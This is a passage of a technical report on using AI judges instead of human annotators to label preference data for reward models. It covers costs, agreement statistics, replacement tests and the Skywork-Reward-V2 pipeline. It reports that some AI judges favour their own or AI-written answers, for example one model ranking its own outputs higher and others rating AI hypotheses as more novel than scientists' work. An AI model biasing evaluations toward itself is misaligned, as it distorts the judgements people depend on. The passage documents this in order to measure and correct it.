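For $1,000 to buy 10,000 human examples, the price would have to fall to 10 cents each. It may not have to fall that far, because the team tested nothing between 769 and 10,000 HelpSteer3 examples, and the human curve could have crossed the synthetic one anywhere in that range. On summaries, the price doesn't matter within the range tested, because even if human examples were free, models trained on 10,000 of them would still have done worse than those trained on synthetic examples.

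A lower price for AI labels would change little either. Judging made up about 99% of the cost of the synthetic data, and with two verdicts per comparison, one in each order, a helpfulness example would have cost less than a tenth of a cent. But the synthetic results stopped improving well before $1,000, so cheaper examples of the same kind would not have helped.

The team spent no more than $1,000 on synthetic data and used small open models throughout. It expects that a stronger generator could raise the ceiling on performance. A budget of $13,000 for 10,000 examples would let a buyer spend over 100 times as much on each synthetic helpfulness example, enough to use far more capable models. Nobody has compared that option with human data at the same price.

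### Demonstrations or preferences?

A team's annotation budget also has to cover demonstrations, which are example answers for the policy to imitate before it trains on preferences or rewards. Wang, Verma and colleagues looked for the best way to divide the budget. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness, with budgets of up to 15,000 examples. They tried spending 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each budget on demonstrations.

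On most tasks, the split did not need to be exact. Between 55% and 75% of the possible range of splits gave results within 10% of the best. This range was generally wider for larger models, and splits that worked on a small model usually worked on a large one. A team can therefore test a few splits cheaply on a small model before committing its budget.

Ten percent is a generous margin, however. If the best split scores 70, one that scores 63 counts as nearly optimal, and closing that 7-point gap could take several doublings of the data. The acceptable range widens with size partly because a higher best score allows a larger drop in points. The findings apply to budgets of at least 5,000 examples, because smaller budgets gave erratic results. The main analysis assumes that a demonstration costs the same as a comparison. When demonstrations cost more, the acceptable range was even wider.

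### Where AI labels are weak

Summaries and everyday questions are easy for an AI judge to assess. *Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a harder task: telling which of two research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Its benchmark is called TASTE, but it is unrelated to the graphic design study of the same name.

An AI system wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers, from a pool of ten, scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and gave scores at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time.

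The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. Nearly all the others scored within the range that guessing would produce, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on other benchmarks. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the benchmark can't show which model is best.

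By the noise formula, a label that is right 77% of the time carries about seven times the signal of one that is right 60% of the time. At a cent or two each, the AI labels would still be good value if the models' errors were random, as the formula assumes, but some were systematic. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the research question, although their instructions, like the researchers', said not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Fable 5 did better on the other 74 pairs, with 69% accuracy.

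Unfiltered human labels were no better. Before discussion or any filter for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time on proposals for the same question. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised this to 68%. A team that bought one quick label per pair from these experts would have paid far more and learned very little.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the test gave neither side a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which went from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest, but it was the only model that improved consistently.

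Other studies of research ideas are more favourable to AI. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, and a smaller Qwen model's at 0.43. The experts and models all agreed least about whether an idea was sound. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best AI judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. An average is less noisy than one person's scores, so a third, equally reliable expert should correlate with it at about 0.63. The AI judges were therefore close to expert level, but probably slightly below it.

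These results may differ from TASTE's because the ideas came from six systems in one study and nine in the other, while a single system wrote all the TASTE proposals. If some systems are plainly better than others, a judge can do well by noticing which ones are better. The TASTE proposals are similarly polished and differ mainly in whether the research is worth doing.

Detailed criteria seem to help AI judges a great deal. In *SecRespond* (2026), AI judges and a security expert used the same marking scheme to grade how well AI agents had responded to a computer break-in, and their scores correlated at 0.96. However, only one expert took part, and a scheme that spells out what earns each point leaves little room for judgement.

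AI labellers did worse in medicine. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had AI models repeat clinical specialists' comparisons of answers from several tools. The models generally picked the same best tool as the specialists but ranked the rest differently. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one, averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. Assuming no ties, these models put about 73% and 63% of the pairs of tools in the specialists' order. GPT-5.5 averaged −0.20, or 40%, largely because it favoured its own answers. All three models also reported more lopsided wins than the specialists did.

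AI judges can also favour AI writing in general. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared AI judges with 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas and found only weak agreement. The experts marked weak ideas harshly, while the models rated almost everything as acceptable. Two older models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own (7.3 to 6.2 and 6.7 to 4.4), but the experts' ratings did not support this. A reward model trained on such labels could learn to mark down original human work. Lee and colleagues advised in 2023 that trained human experts should remain the standard in medicine, law and employment, and the clinical results suggest this still holds for medicine.

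## How can AI labels be checked before they are used?

AI labels come close to expert judgement on some tasks and are barely better than guessing on others, so good results on one task are weak evidence about another. Before paying for a full set of AI labels, a team can compare a few hundred of them with human labels on its own prompts.

### The procedure

1. Draw comparisons at random from the prompts the policy will face, with responses from the models that will supply the training data. Set some aside for adjusting the AI labeller's instructions, and don't use those in the check. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even looking over the disagreements and tweaking the prompt fits the judge to those items, which makes its errors look rarer than they are.
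2. Have at least three people label every comparison, independently and without seeing the AI's verdict. They should come from the group the AI would replace, since AI judges may side more often with crowd workers than with experts, as Jha found. Keep every label, along with an anonymous identifier for the person who gave it.
3. Compare AI–human agreement with human–human agreement on the same comparisons. Agreement of 75% is poor if people agree with one another 90% of the time, and very good if they agree 70% of the time.
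4. Break the results down by topic and difficulty.
5. Train a reward model on a trial batch of AI labels and test it on human labels that played no part in the earlier steps.

At $1.30 a label, three labels on each of 1,000 comparisons cost $3,900.

In the third step, teams often measure how well the AI agrees with the majority vote of their labellers, then compare that figure with the agreement between pairs of individuals. This can make the AI look better than it is. Suppose three people and an AI are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Any two of the people agree 68% of the time, but the AI agrees with the majority 74% of the time, because the majority is right more often than any one person. The AI looks better than a human labeller even though they are equally accurate. Comparing the AI with one person at a time avoids this problem.

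### How many comparisons to check

If the AI agrees with a person on a share p of n comparisons, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Comparisons checked | Margin at 75% agreement | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 points | 63% to 87% |
| 100 | 8 points | 67% to 83% |
| 400 | 4 points | 71% to 79% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 points | 72% to 78% |

With 50 comparisons, a team can't tell an AI labeller that agrees with human labels 65% of the time from one that agrees 85% of the time. If the human labels were always right, each label from the better labeller would carry more than five times the signal. Banerjee and colleagues' budget experiment checked its AI judge on 50 comparisons, which was also too few to make this distinction.

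The formula is only approximate for small samples. For yes-or-no data, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, which gives about 62% to 85% for the first row.

Splitting the results by topic widens the margin of error. If 400 comparisons cover eight topics equally, each topic has 50, and its margin is back to 12 points. With eight topics, there is also about a one-in-three chance that at least one result falls outside its 95% margin by luck. If a topic looks weak, it is therefore worth collecting another 100 or 200 human labels there before drawing conclusions.

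A simple way to sort comparisons by difficulty is to separate those on which all three people agreed from those on which they split. Human–human agreement in the first group is 100% by definition, so only the AI's results are informative there. The AI's disagreements with a divided panel may do little harm. Someone should read the cases where it contradicted a unanimous panel, because those are more likely to be errors and may have a common cause.

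### Reading agreement beside kappa

Suppose people prefer the longer response in 80% of comparisons. An AI labeller that ignores the content and always picks the longer response agrees with them 80% of the time. A second labeller judges the content, also picks the longer response 80% of the time, and agrees with people on 78% of comparisons. The first labeller has higher raw agreement, but the second has a higher Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement is 80% for the first and 68% for the second, so their kappas are 0 and 0.31.

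Kappa exposes the shortcut only if the team records each label as "longer" or "shorter". If it records "first" or "second" and shows the responses in random order, chance agreement is 50%, and the labeller that looks only at length gets a kappa of 0.6. Kappa is then just twice the agreement rate minus one, so it gives no extra information. It is therefore worth calculating kappa several times, first classing responses by length, then by the model that wrote them, and then by whether they refuse the request.

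Kappa can be low even when few AI labels are wrong. If people and the AI each prefer the refusal in 95% of comparisons about dangerous requests, 94% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.37. The agreement rate measures how often the AI's labels match people's, and kappa adjusts that rate for agreement that could come from habitually favoring the same kind of response.

### When can an AI replace a labeller?

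Two statistical tests provide rules for deciding how far below human agreement an AI may fall and whether a small difference is just chance, which agreement rates alone can't settle.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the AI with each labeller in turn to see which of the two better matches the rest of the group. Their alternative annotator test, or alt-test, works as follows:

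1. Set one labeller aside.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining labellers who agree with the AI and the share who agree with the absent labeller. Whichever has the larger share wins the item, and a tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the AI's share of wins and ties is significantly higher than the labeller's share minus an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat for every labeller, with a correction for running several tests.
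5. Accept the AI as a replacement if it passes against at least half of the labellers.

If three people vote A, A and B, and the AI picks A, the AI beats the person who chose B and ties with the other two.

The allowance, ε, reflects the cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The value for experts is generous, because an AI could do worse than an expert on 25% of items, do better on only 10%, and still pass with enough data.

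They tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception among the preference data was MT-Bench, where no model passed the main test. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of those comparisons, while pairs of people agreed on 66%, so comparing these two figures alone would have made it look as good as a person. But passing was difficult with only 120 items and about two labels on each, and newer models may do better.

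An AI can also pass the test because the human labellers are careless. Calderon and colleagues advise reporting how well the labellers agree and, if agreement is low, setting ε below 0.1 and using more items. They also describe a version for projects with only one expert, which compares how closely the AI and less qualified labellers match the expert's labels.

The alt-test needs the same people to label many of the same items, but large projects often spread comparisons across hundreds of workers. In November 2026, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed that requirement. Their AltRA-Test measures how agreement within a small panel changes when the AI takes one person's place:

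1. Resample the items at random, with repeats allowed, and draw three human labels for each.
2. Measure agreement among the three with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of labellers.
3. Replace one human label on each item with the AI's label and measure agreement again.
4. Repeat a few hundred times. The AI passes if agreement stays within the allowance in at least 95% of the repetitions.

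The allowance is 10% of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). Suppose people choose between two equally common options and agree 70% of the time. Alpha is then 0.40 and the allowance is 0.06. A panel of three contains three pairs, and replacing one person with the AI changes two of them. The AI's agreement with individual people must therefore exceed 65.5% by enough to rule out chance.

| | Alt-test | AltRA-Test |
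|---|---|---|
| What it compares | The AI with each labeller | A human panel with the same panel after the AI joins |
| Labellers | At least three, with many items in common | Any, with at least three labels per item |
| Items | 50 to 100 | About 100, more for two-option labels |
| Replacement allowed if | The AI passes against at least half the labellers | Agreement falls by no more than 10% of human disagreement |

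In simulations with four possible labels, AI labellers that were better than the human labellers passed the check 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200, while worse ones passed less than 5% of the time. With two possible labels, better AI labellers passed only 82% of the time with 200 items. A team that collects choices between two responses should therefore plan on several hundred items.

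Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. The second figure is probably too high, because the prompts were chosen and tested on the same items. The task mattered more than the model. Every text model passed at predicting the star ratings in restaurant reviews, but none passed at judging how persuasive an argument was.

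On MultiPref, the dataset with both expert and crowd labels, alpha among people was only 0.28. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while adding Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.12, well outside the allowance.

Low human agreement makes the test too easy to pass. When alpha among simulated people was below 0.05, an AI that answered at random passed in 62% to 92% of runs. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their preference datasets fall below this threshold, including comparisons of images (0.12), videos (0.04) and synthetic speech (0.01). An AI that passes on such data may be no more informative than the people it replaces, so the team should first improve its instructions or its choice of labellers.

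The alt-test and the AltRA-Test gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases, but on a dataset about irony, nine of eleven models passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the alt-test. There is no answer key to show which verdicts were right, so a team should choose its test and allowance before seeing any results.

Passing is also weak evidence that an AI represents minorities among the labellers. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed the AltRA-Test when Omar and colleagues pooled everyone's labels, but only one passed within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. This matters most when the labels are meant to represent public opinion. Both tests compare the AI with the available human labellers, so neither can detect a mistake that the AI and those labellers share.

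### Order and output format

The same model can give quite different labels depending on how a team asks for them. When Jha swapped the order of the two responses, three open models changed their choice of winner on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of comparisons. The first two are both Qwen models, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about others in its family.

On those comparisons, the order of the responses determined the verdict. A team that labeled each pair only once, with the responses in random order, would get effectively random labels on a quarter to almost half of its data. Always putting the stronger model's response first would be worse, because the reward model could learn the position bias as a preference for one model's style.

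Having the AI judge each pair of responses in both orders takes twice as many judgments, but it reveals unreliable labels, where the verdict changes with the order. The team can drop those comparisons or average the two verdicts. Dropping them also removes many close comparisons, which are useful in training.

Averaging has a subtler flaw, which Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, avoid by adding a position term b to the Bradley–Terry model:

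P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B) ± b)))

The sign is plus when A comes first and minus when B does. Suppose A is better by 0.5 and the judge favours the first position with b = 2. The judge prefers A 92% of the time when A comes first and 18% of the time when it comes second. The average is 55%, but without position bias it would be 62%. Averaging the two orders picks the right winner here but understates the gap. Fitting b separately avoids this without showing every pair in both orders, but the same responses must recur across linked comparisons, which is common when ranking models but rare in training data.

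Cai and colleagues treat position bias and disagreement with people as separate faults, so passing a swap test is no evidence that a judge's labels match human ones.

The output format can matter even more than the order. Jha had one judge give its verdict either as a bare digit or inside JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. With the same prompt and random seed, the two verdicts matched on only 47.2% of 500 comparisons; 146 moved from A to B and only 3 from B to A. When Jha filled in the surrounding JSON text and read off the model's next choice, 94.6% of the labels matched the original JSON verdicts, so the extra text seems to have changed the judgement. Changing the model, prompt or format therefore means checking the labels again.

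### Why more judges may add little

Using a panel of different AI judges may reduce the effect of any single judge's biases. If each judge is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time with three judges and 93% with seven.

However, judges trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Suppose a confident tone causes every judge to err on the same 15% of comparisons, their other errors are independent, and each judge is still right 75% of the time overall.

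| Judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared errors on 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 82% |
| 7 | 93% | 85% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85% |

Going from three judges to seven adds nine points in the first case and three in the second, for the same money.

A similar calculation applies to averaging scores. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation r, then n equally reliable judges reduce the error as much as

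n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r at 0.5, seven judges are worth 1.75, and no panel of any size is worth more than two.

A team can estimate the correlation between two AI judges' errors from its human-checked comparisons. If each judge is wrong 25% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 6% of comparisons. If both are wrong on 18%, the correlation is 0.63, and the pair gives about as much information as 1.2 independent judges. Comparisons with unanimous human labels are best for this estimate, because a mistaken human label can make both judges look wrong when they are right.

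Larger panels also need more human labels. Seven judges choosing between two options can produce 128 combinations of verdicts, so a team with 400 human labels has only about three per combination to learn what each one means. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared tables that treat each combination separately with simpler methods, such as averaging the judges or weighting them by reliability. Across four benchmarks and several budgets, the simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 cases, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11 of the 20.

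The full table was useful in artificial data where the right answer depended on the combination of six judges' verdicts. Its error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once the human labels covered all the combinations. Zhu and colleagues recommend setting aside some human labels to choose the size of the panel and a method for combining its verdicts.

Asking one model several times in different words makes an even weaker panel. In Omar and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote over three prompts to the same model had a pass rate of 41%, compared with 37% for the simplest prompt alone.

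### Correcting an average

Sometimes a team doesn't need every label to be right. It may only want to know how often people would prefer a new policy to the old one. Prediction-powered inference estimates an average like this from many AI judgements and a small random sample of human ones. In the form that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe, the estimate is

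human average + λ × (AI average on the rest − AI average on the human sample)

where λ sets how much weight the AI gets. With λ at 0, the estimate uses only the human labels.

Suppose a team has 10,000 comparisons between the two policies, and people label a random 400 of them. On those 400, people prefer the new policy 57% of the time and the AI prefers it 64% of the time. On the other 9,600, the AI prefers it 62% of the time. With λ at 1, the estimate is 57 + (62 − 64), or 55%. This equals the AI's 62% minus the 7 points by which it overrated the new policy on the 400 that people labeled.

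The correction removes the AI's bias but doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. If the AI and people disagree on 25% of the 400 comparisons, the margin is about 5 points with λ at 1, no better than with the human labels alone. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the best λ, which is about 0.48 in this case. With that value, the estimate is 56% and the margin is 4.3 points.

The gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the AI's labels and people's. With a human sample of m out of N comparisons, the result is about as precise as

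m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

human labels would be on their own. In the example, ρ² is 0.235, so the 400 labels are worth about 516. If ρ² were 0.4, they would be worth about 650.

In guidance from September 2026, Arawjo suggests that adding AI labels to human labels becomes useful when the squared correlation between them (ρ²) is about 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. In simulations at that level, 100 human labels combined with AI labels were as informative as about 150 human labels alone. At a ρ² of 0.6, they were as informative as about 230, while below 0.2, or a kappa of roughly 0.43, the AI wasn't worth using. When both options are equally common, a kappa of 0.6 means 80% agreement, which is more than many AI labellers achieve on open-ended questions. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human labels for each policy or condition.

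The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no scores, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced a false finding about 37% of the time, compared with 5% for a sound test. With rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9. This is probably because even a small consistent bias produces a statistically significant difference when a judge's scores contain little random noise.

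Arawjo illustrates the danger with constructed data about an AI that gives feedback on practice job interviews. New instructions to write more plainly improved the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter. The AI judge gave higher scores to longer feedback, so its raw scores showed no improvement, even though they agreed well with human scores overall. Human scores on 15 items per version were enough to bring the estimated improvement to 1.43 points.

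**Prediction-powered inference corrects an average but not the individual labels.** In the win-rate example, about 2,400 of the 9,600 AI labels differ from what a person would have chosen, and the correction can't identify which ones. A reward model trained on the AI labels would still learn from those mistakes.

Cai and colleagues estimate a human preference score for each item rather than a single average. They use comparisons from AI judges to find the main ways the judges' rankings vary, then use a few human comparisons to estimate where human preferences fall within that variation. This works well only if human preferences are close to some blend of the AI judges' preferences.

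### Testing the labels in a reward model

The agreement rate doesn't separate random errors from systematic ones, so it can't fully predict how good the reward model will be. In the last step of the procedure, the team therefore trains a trial reward model on 10,000 AI labels and measures its pairwise accuracy on the held-out human labels. At a cent or two each, the AI labels cost $100 to $200.

It helps to test the reward model and the AI labeller on the same comparisons. If the reward model is more accurate than the labels it learned from, many of the labelling errors have averaged out. If both are wrong on the same comparisons, such as those where people preferred the shorter response, the error is probably systematic. The team should then change the instructions or the labeller and run the trial again.

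Comparing the reward model trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels, or with an existing reward model, is also useful. If the two models disagree on 20% of the test comparisons, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about 4.4 percentage points with 400 comparisons and 2.8 with 1,000. Detecting a difference of one point, roughly the gain from doubling the data, would require nearly 8,000.

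A small deficit on this test isn't a reason to reject AI labels, because the less accurate reward models in Lee and colleagues' experiments still produced policies that people liked just as much. If the result is close, the team can have each reward model pick the best of 16 responses to each of 400 new prompts, then ask people which picks they prefer. This shows how the reward models behave when choosing among many responses, and takes only 400 more human labels.

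## How can a few human labels guide many AI labels?

Besides adding a comparison to a dataset, people can use a human label to give AI judges an example, find where a reward model goes wrong, or measure an AI labeller's bias so that training can correct for it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used human labels as examples and to find errors. The project started with 40 million public comparisons, and people checked fewer than 500,000.

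### Stage one: people, tools and AI judges

The comparisons came from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% contained text written by language models. Before anyone judged a pair, language models wrote a description of it. The description covered the type of task, whether the question had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a good response should do, and a guideline for choosing between the responses. When people checked 500 descriptions, they agreed with the task type 96% of the time and with whether the question had an objective answer 87% of the time.

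Stage one began with the 80,000 Skywork-Reward comparisons and ran for eight rounds. Each round had four steps:

1. People label a small set of comparisons, following the guideline. They must use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They may consult chatbots but must make the final decision themselves.
2. The team trains a reward model on the AI-labelled comparisons and tests it on the human-labelled ones.
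3. A search retrieves unchecked pairs that resemble the reward model's mistakes. Each mistake brings in up to eight similar pairs. If the model is right with probability p, the search retrieves 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a hesitant 60% brings in four and a confident 95% only one.
4. Several AI judges label the retrieved pairs. Their prompt includes up to eight similar comparisons that people have already labelled. Each judge votes several times, and the team combines the votes within each model and then across models.

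One human label can influence many AI labels because it helps determine which pairs the AI judges see and then guides their decisions. Stage one produced roughly a million comparisons.

### Stage two: filtering without people

Most of the 40 million comparisons already had a label from their original source. In stage two, the team used two reward models to decide which of these labels to trust. One was the best model from stage one, and the other was trained only on human-checked labels. A comparison stayed in the dataset if its original label matched the choice of the model trained on human-checked labels and the choice of either the stage-one model or the AI judges. The judges were used only when the stage-one model disagreed with the original label, which kept the cost down.

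The filter kept 26 million comparisons. The team asked people to review a random sample of its decisions. These reviewers agreed with 86% of the labels it had kept, and for labels it had rejected, they preferred the other response 92% of the time. With two older Skywork reward models together as the filter, the figures were only 71% and 60%. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence on its own that a label is correct, and its reliability depends heavily on the models' training data.

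If 14% of the kept labels are wrong at random, they carry about half the signal of perfect labels, by the noise formula. That loss hardly matters with 26 million comparisons. But both filtering models were trained on labels from the same small group of annotators, so some of the remaining errors are probably shared rather than random.

Since the rejected labels were usually wrong, the team also reversed them and added them back. This raised the average score of its 8-billion-parameter reward model on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

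### What did the human work add?

The team tested whether curation helped, using an early version of the dataset with 16 million comparisons. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to the initial 80,000 did not improve the reward model, whereas adding curated data kept improving it.

The team varied the first round of stage one to find out which parts of the procedure mattered. Filtering the new comparisons with AI judges alone added 0.1 points to the average benchmark score, which could easily be chance, while human curation added 2.3 points. Giving the AI judges similar human-labelled examples improved on plain AI labelling by 0.9 points, at almost no extra cost.

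Another experiment varied what the human labellers had to work with.

| What labellers could use | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model, no new labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The above and the AI-written description | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The above, search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Each row uses a different set of comparisons, and reward models trained on those sets differed by up to 0.6 points even before relabelling. The 0.4-point gain from unaided labelling is therefore within the noise, but the 3.2-point gain isn't. Most of the larger gain came from help that included leading language models, so the experiment shows the value of people working with AI rather than of human judgement alone.

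A one-round test could miss benefits that build up over time, so the team also ran a version without human guidance for all eight rounds. It scored 74.2, compared with 79.0 for the human-guided version. When both versions also reversed the labels they had rejected, the unguided version scored 74.5 and the guided version 83.0. The gap may understate the human contribution, because the unguided version reused the comparisons that the guided pipeline had gathered, and apparently its reward models too.

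An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 curated comparisons, 1.8% of the early dataset, beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. However, those comparisons had been through the whole pipeline, so a team with a small budget that started from nothing would still have to pay for the labels, judges and reward models used to select them.

### Cost and possible bias in the benchmarks

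Fewer than 20 trained annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which implies 80,000 to 120,000 labels. The team estimates that each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70, for a total of $8,000 to $84,000. Elsewhere it says only that people fully checked fewer than 500,000 comparisons, which would cost up to $350,000. Some researchers also labelled comparisons without pay. These costs exclude the AI judges and computing.

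The team suggests budgeting 50 cents for a human label, 5 cents for an AI label guided by human examples, and 1 cent for a comparison that only goes through the filter. At those prices, $50,000 would buy 50,000 human labels, 300,000 guided AI labels and a million filtered comparisons together.

The benchmark scores could be too high if the training data contained the test questions. The team removed any comparison that shared 13 consecutive words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt, then searched for shorter overlaps in both prompts and responses and found no further contamination. This check catches copied text, but it can miss similarities between training and test data that come from the same source. When the team trained reward models on many public datasets separately, a set of 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes gave the best score on the benchmark built from Arena votes but had one of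 the lower averages across all seven benchmarks. A collection drawn from over 40 sources probably resembles at least some of the benchmarks used to test it.

Results outside the public benchmarks are also good, though less dramatic. The 8-billion-parameter reward model matched 81.2% of a private set of human choices, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The team also used it to train two policies, which averaged 3 and 6.5 points more on four chat benchmarks than policies trained against the best older Skywork reward model. These comparisons come from the developers. Other researchers have since used the reward models as judges, but that doesn't test the pipeline that produced them.

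The case for this pipeline is weaker for matters of taste, where *WorldPM* found no benefit from more forum votes. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those they couldn't decide. About three-quarters of the comparisons had objective answers.

### Which pairs should people label?

A team that can afford human labels for only 5% of its comparisons can pick those comparisons at random or try to pick the ones that will improve the reward model most. The second approach is called active learning.

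One approach is to pick pairs whose outcome is uncertain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label on a pair whose better response wins with probability p carries this much information about the difference between the two scores:

p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.05 when 95% of people would choose the same response, so the even match is about five times as informative. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) develops a method based on near-ties and proves a limit on the number of labels it needs. The limit depends on how hard the problem is.

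But this formula ignores how much the responses themselves differ, and near-ties are often almost identical. Fitting the last layer of a reward model is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, as Liu and colleagues explain. Suppose the responses differ by an amount x in a single feature, and the score is that feature times an unknown weight. The information about the weight is then

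x² × p × (1 − p)

If the weight is about 1, this is 0.20 when the scores differ by 1, peaks at 0.44 when they differ by 2.4, and falls to 0.09 when they differ by 6. About 92% of people would agree on the most informative pair. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) similarly recommend choosing varied pairs with moderate differences in score. They also found that labels were more useful when people compared responses to different prompts, instead of the usual two responses to the same prompt.

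A reward model may predict 50% because the two responses are tied or because it hasn't learned enough to tell which is better. Disagreement between several reward models can help distinguish these cases. If they all predict 50%, the pair is probably a tie, and another label would be wasted. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, a label would show which half is right. Asghari and colleagues used this idea with their 100 copies of the reward model's final layers, which increased the model's size by well under 5%.

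Skywork's method instead looks for pairs that resemble known mistakes. It can find errors that a reward model makes with complete confidence, which the other approaches would overlook. But it needs human-checked comparisons from every area that matters, because it can't search for kinds of mistakes nobody has seen.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for suspicious AI labels without needing a human-checked set first. They developed the method at Microsoft, partly for customers whose data only their own experts may see:

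1. A language model labels every comparison.
2. The team trains a reward model on these labels and ranks the comparisons by how strongly it agrees with each label.
3. People check a few labels near the top of the ranking, less than 0.1% of the data, to make sure the AI has broadly understood the task.
4. The labels at the very bottom contradict the general pattern so strongly that the method reverses them automatically. People label the comparisons just above those.
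5. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels it trusts most, then repeats the process.

Xu and colleagues report that this method matched full human labelling on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and OpenAI's summaries with 6% to 7% of the human labels. It works if the AI is right on most easy comparisons, so that its mistakes stand out. A consistent bias towards longer answers wouldn't stand out, because the reward model would share it and the affected labels would rise to the top of the ranking. Only the small check in step 3 could then reveal the bias, and it covers fewer than ten comparisons out of 10,000.

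### When is random selection just as good?

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing response pairs for training reward models and policies. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they generated responses with 30 language models from 12 families. A selection method chose two of these responses, and an LLM judge labelled them. The team then trained a reward model on the comparisons and, separately, trained a policy directly on them with DPO. The table shows the gains over the starting model in percentage points.

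| How the method chose the two responses | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Two responses likely to be excellent | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| A large Qwen model against a tiny one | 10.0 | 13.7 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 2 points for reward models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain outcome was no better than choosing at random, and comparing two probably excellent responses was worse. Choosing the pair with the largest plausible gap was clearly better. This method scores each response high or low within the model's margin of error and picks the pair whose scores could be furthest apart.

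The last row shows the rule of thumb used for nearly half of Olmo 3's preference pairs. It produced the best policies but by far the worst reward models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward models to a lack of variety, since every comparison involves the same two models. A dataset that works well for training a policy directly may therefore be a poor choice for training a reward model.

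The savings were also much smaller for reward models. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs beat policies trained on 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection, a saving of about a third. Needing 20,000 fewer labels saves $26,000 at $1.30 per human label, but only $200 at one cent per AI label. Since the method first has to generate 30 responses to every prompt, it makes little sense for cheap AI labels.

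Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from active selection even for policies. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons of the current policy's own responses. Their method chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the response pairs with the largest estimated difference in quality. The resulting policies won about as often as those trained on random pairs, although each cycle of selection and training took 20 times as long.

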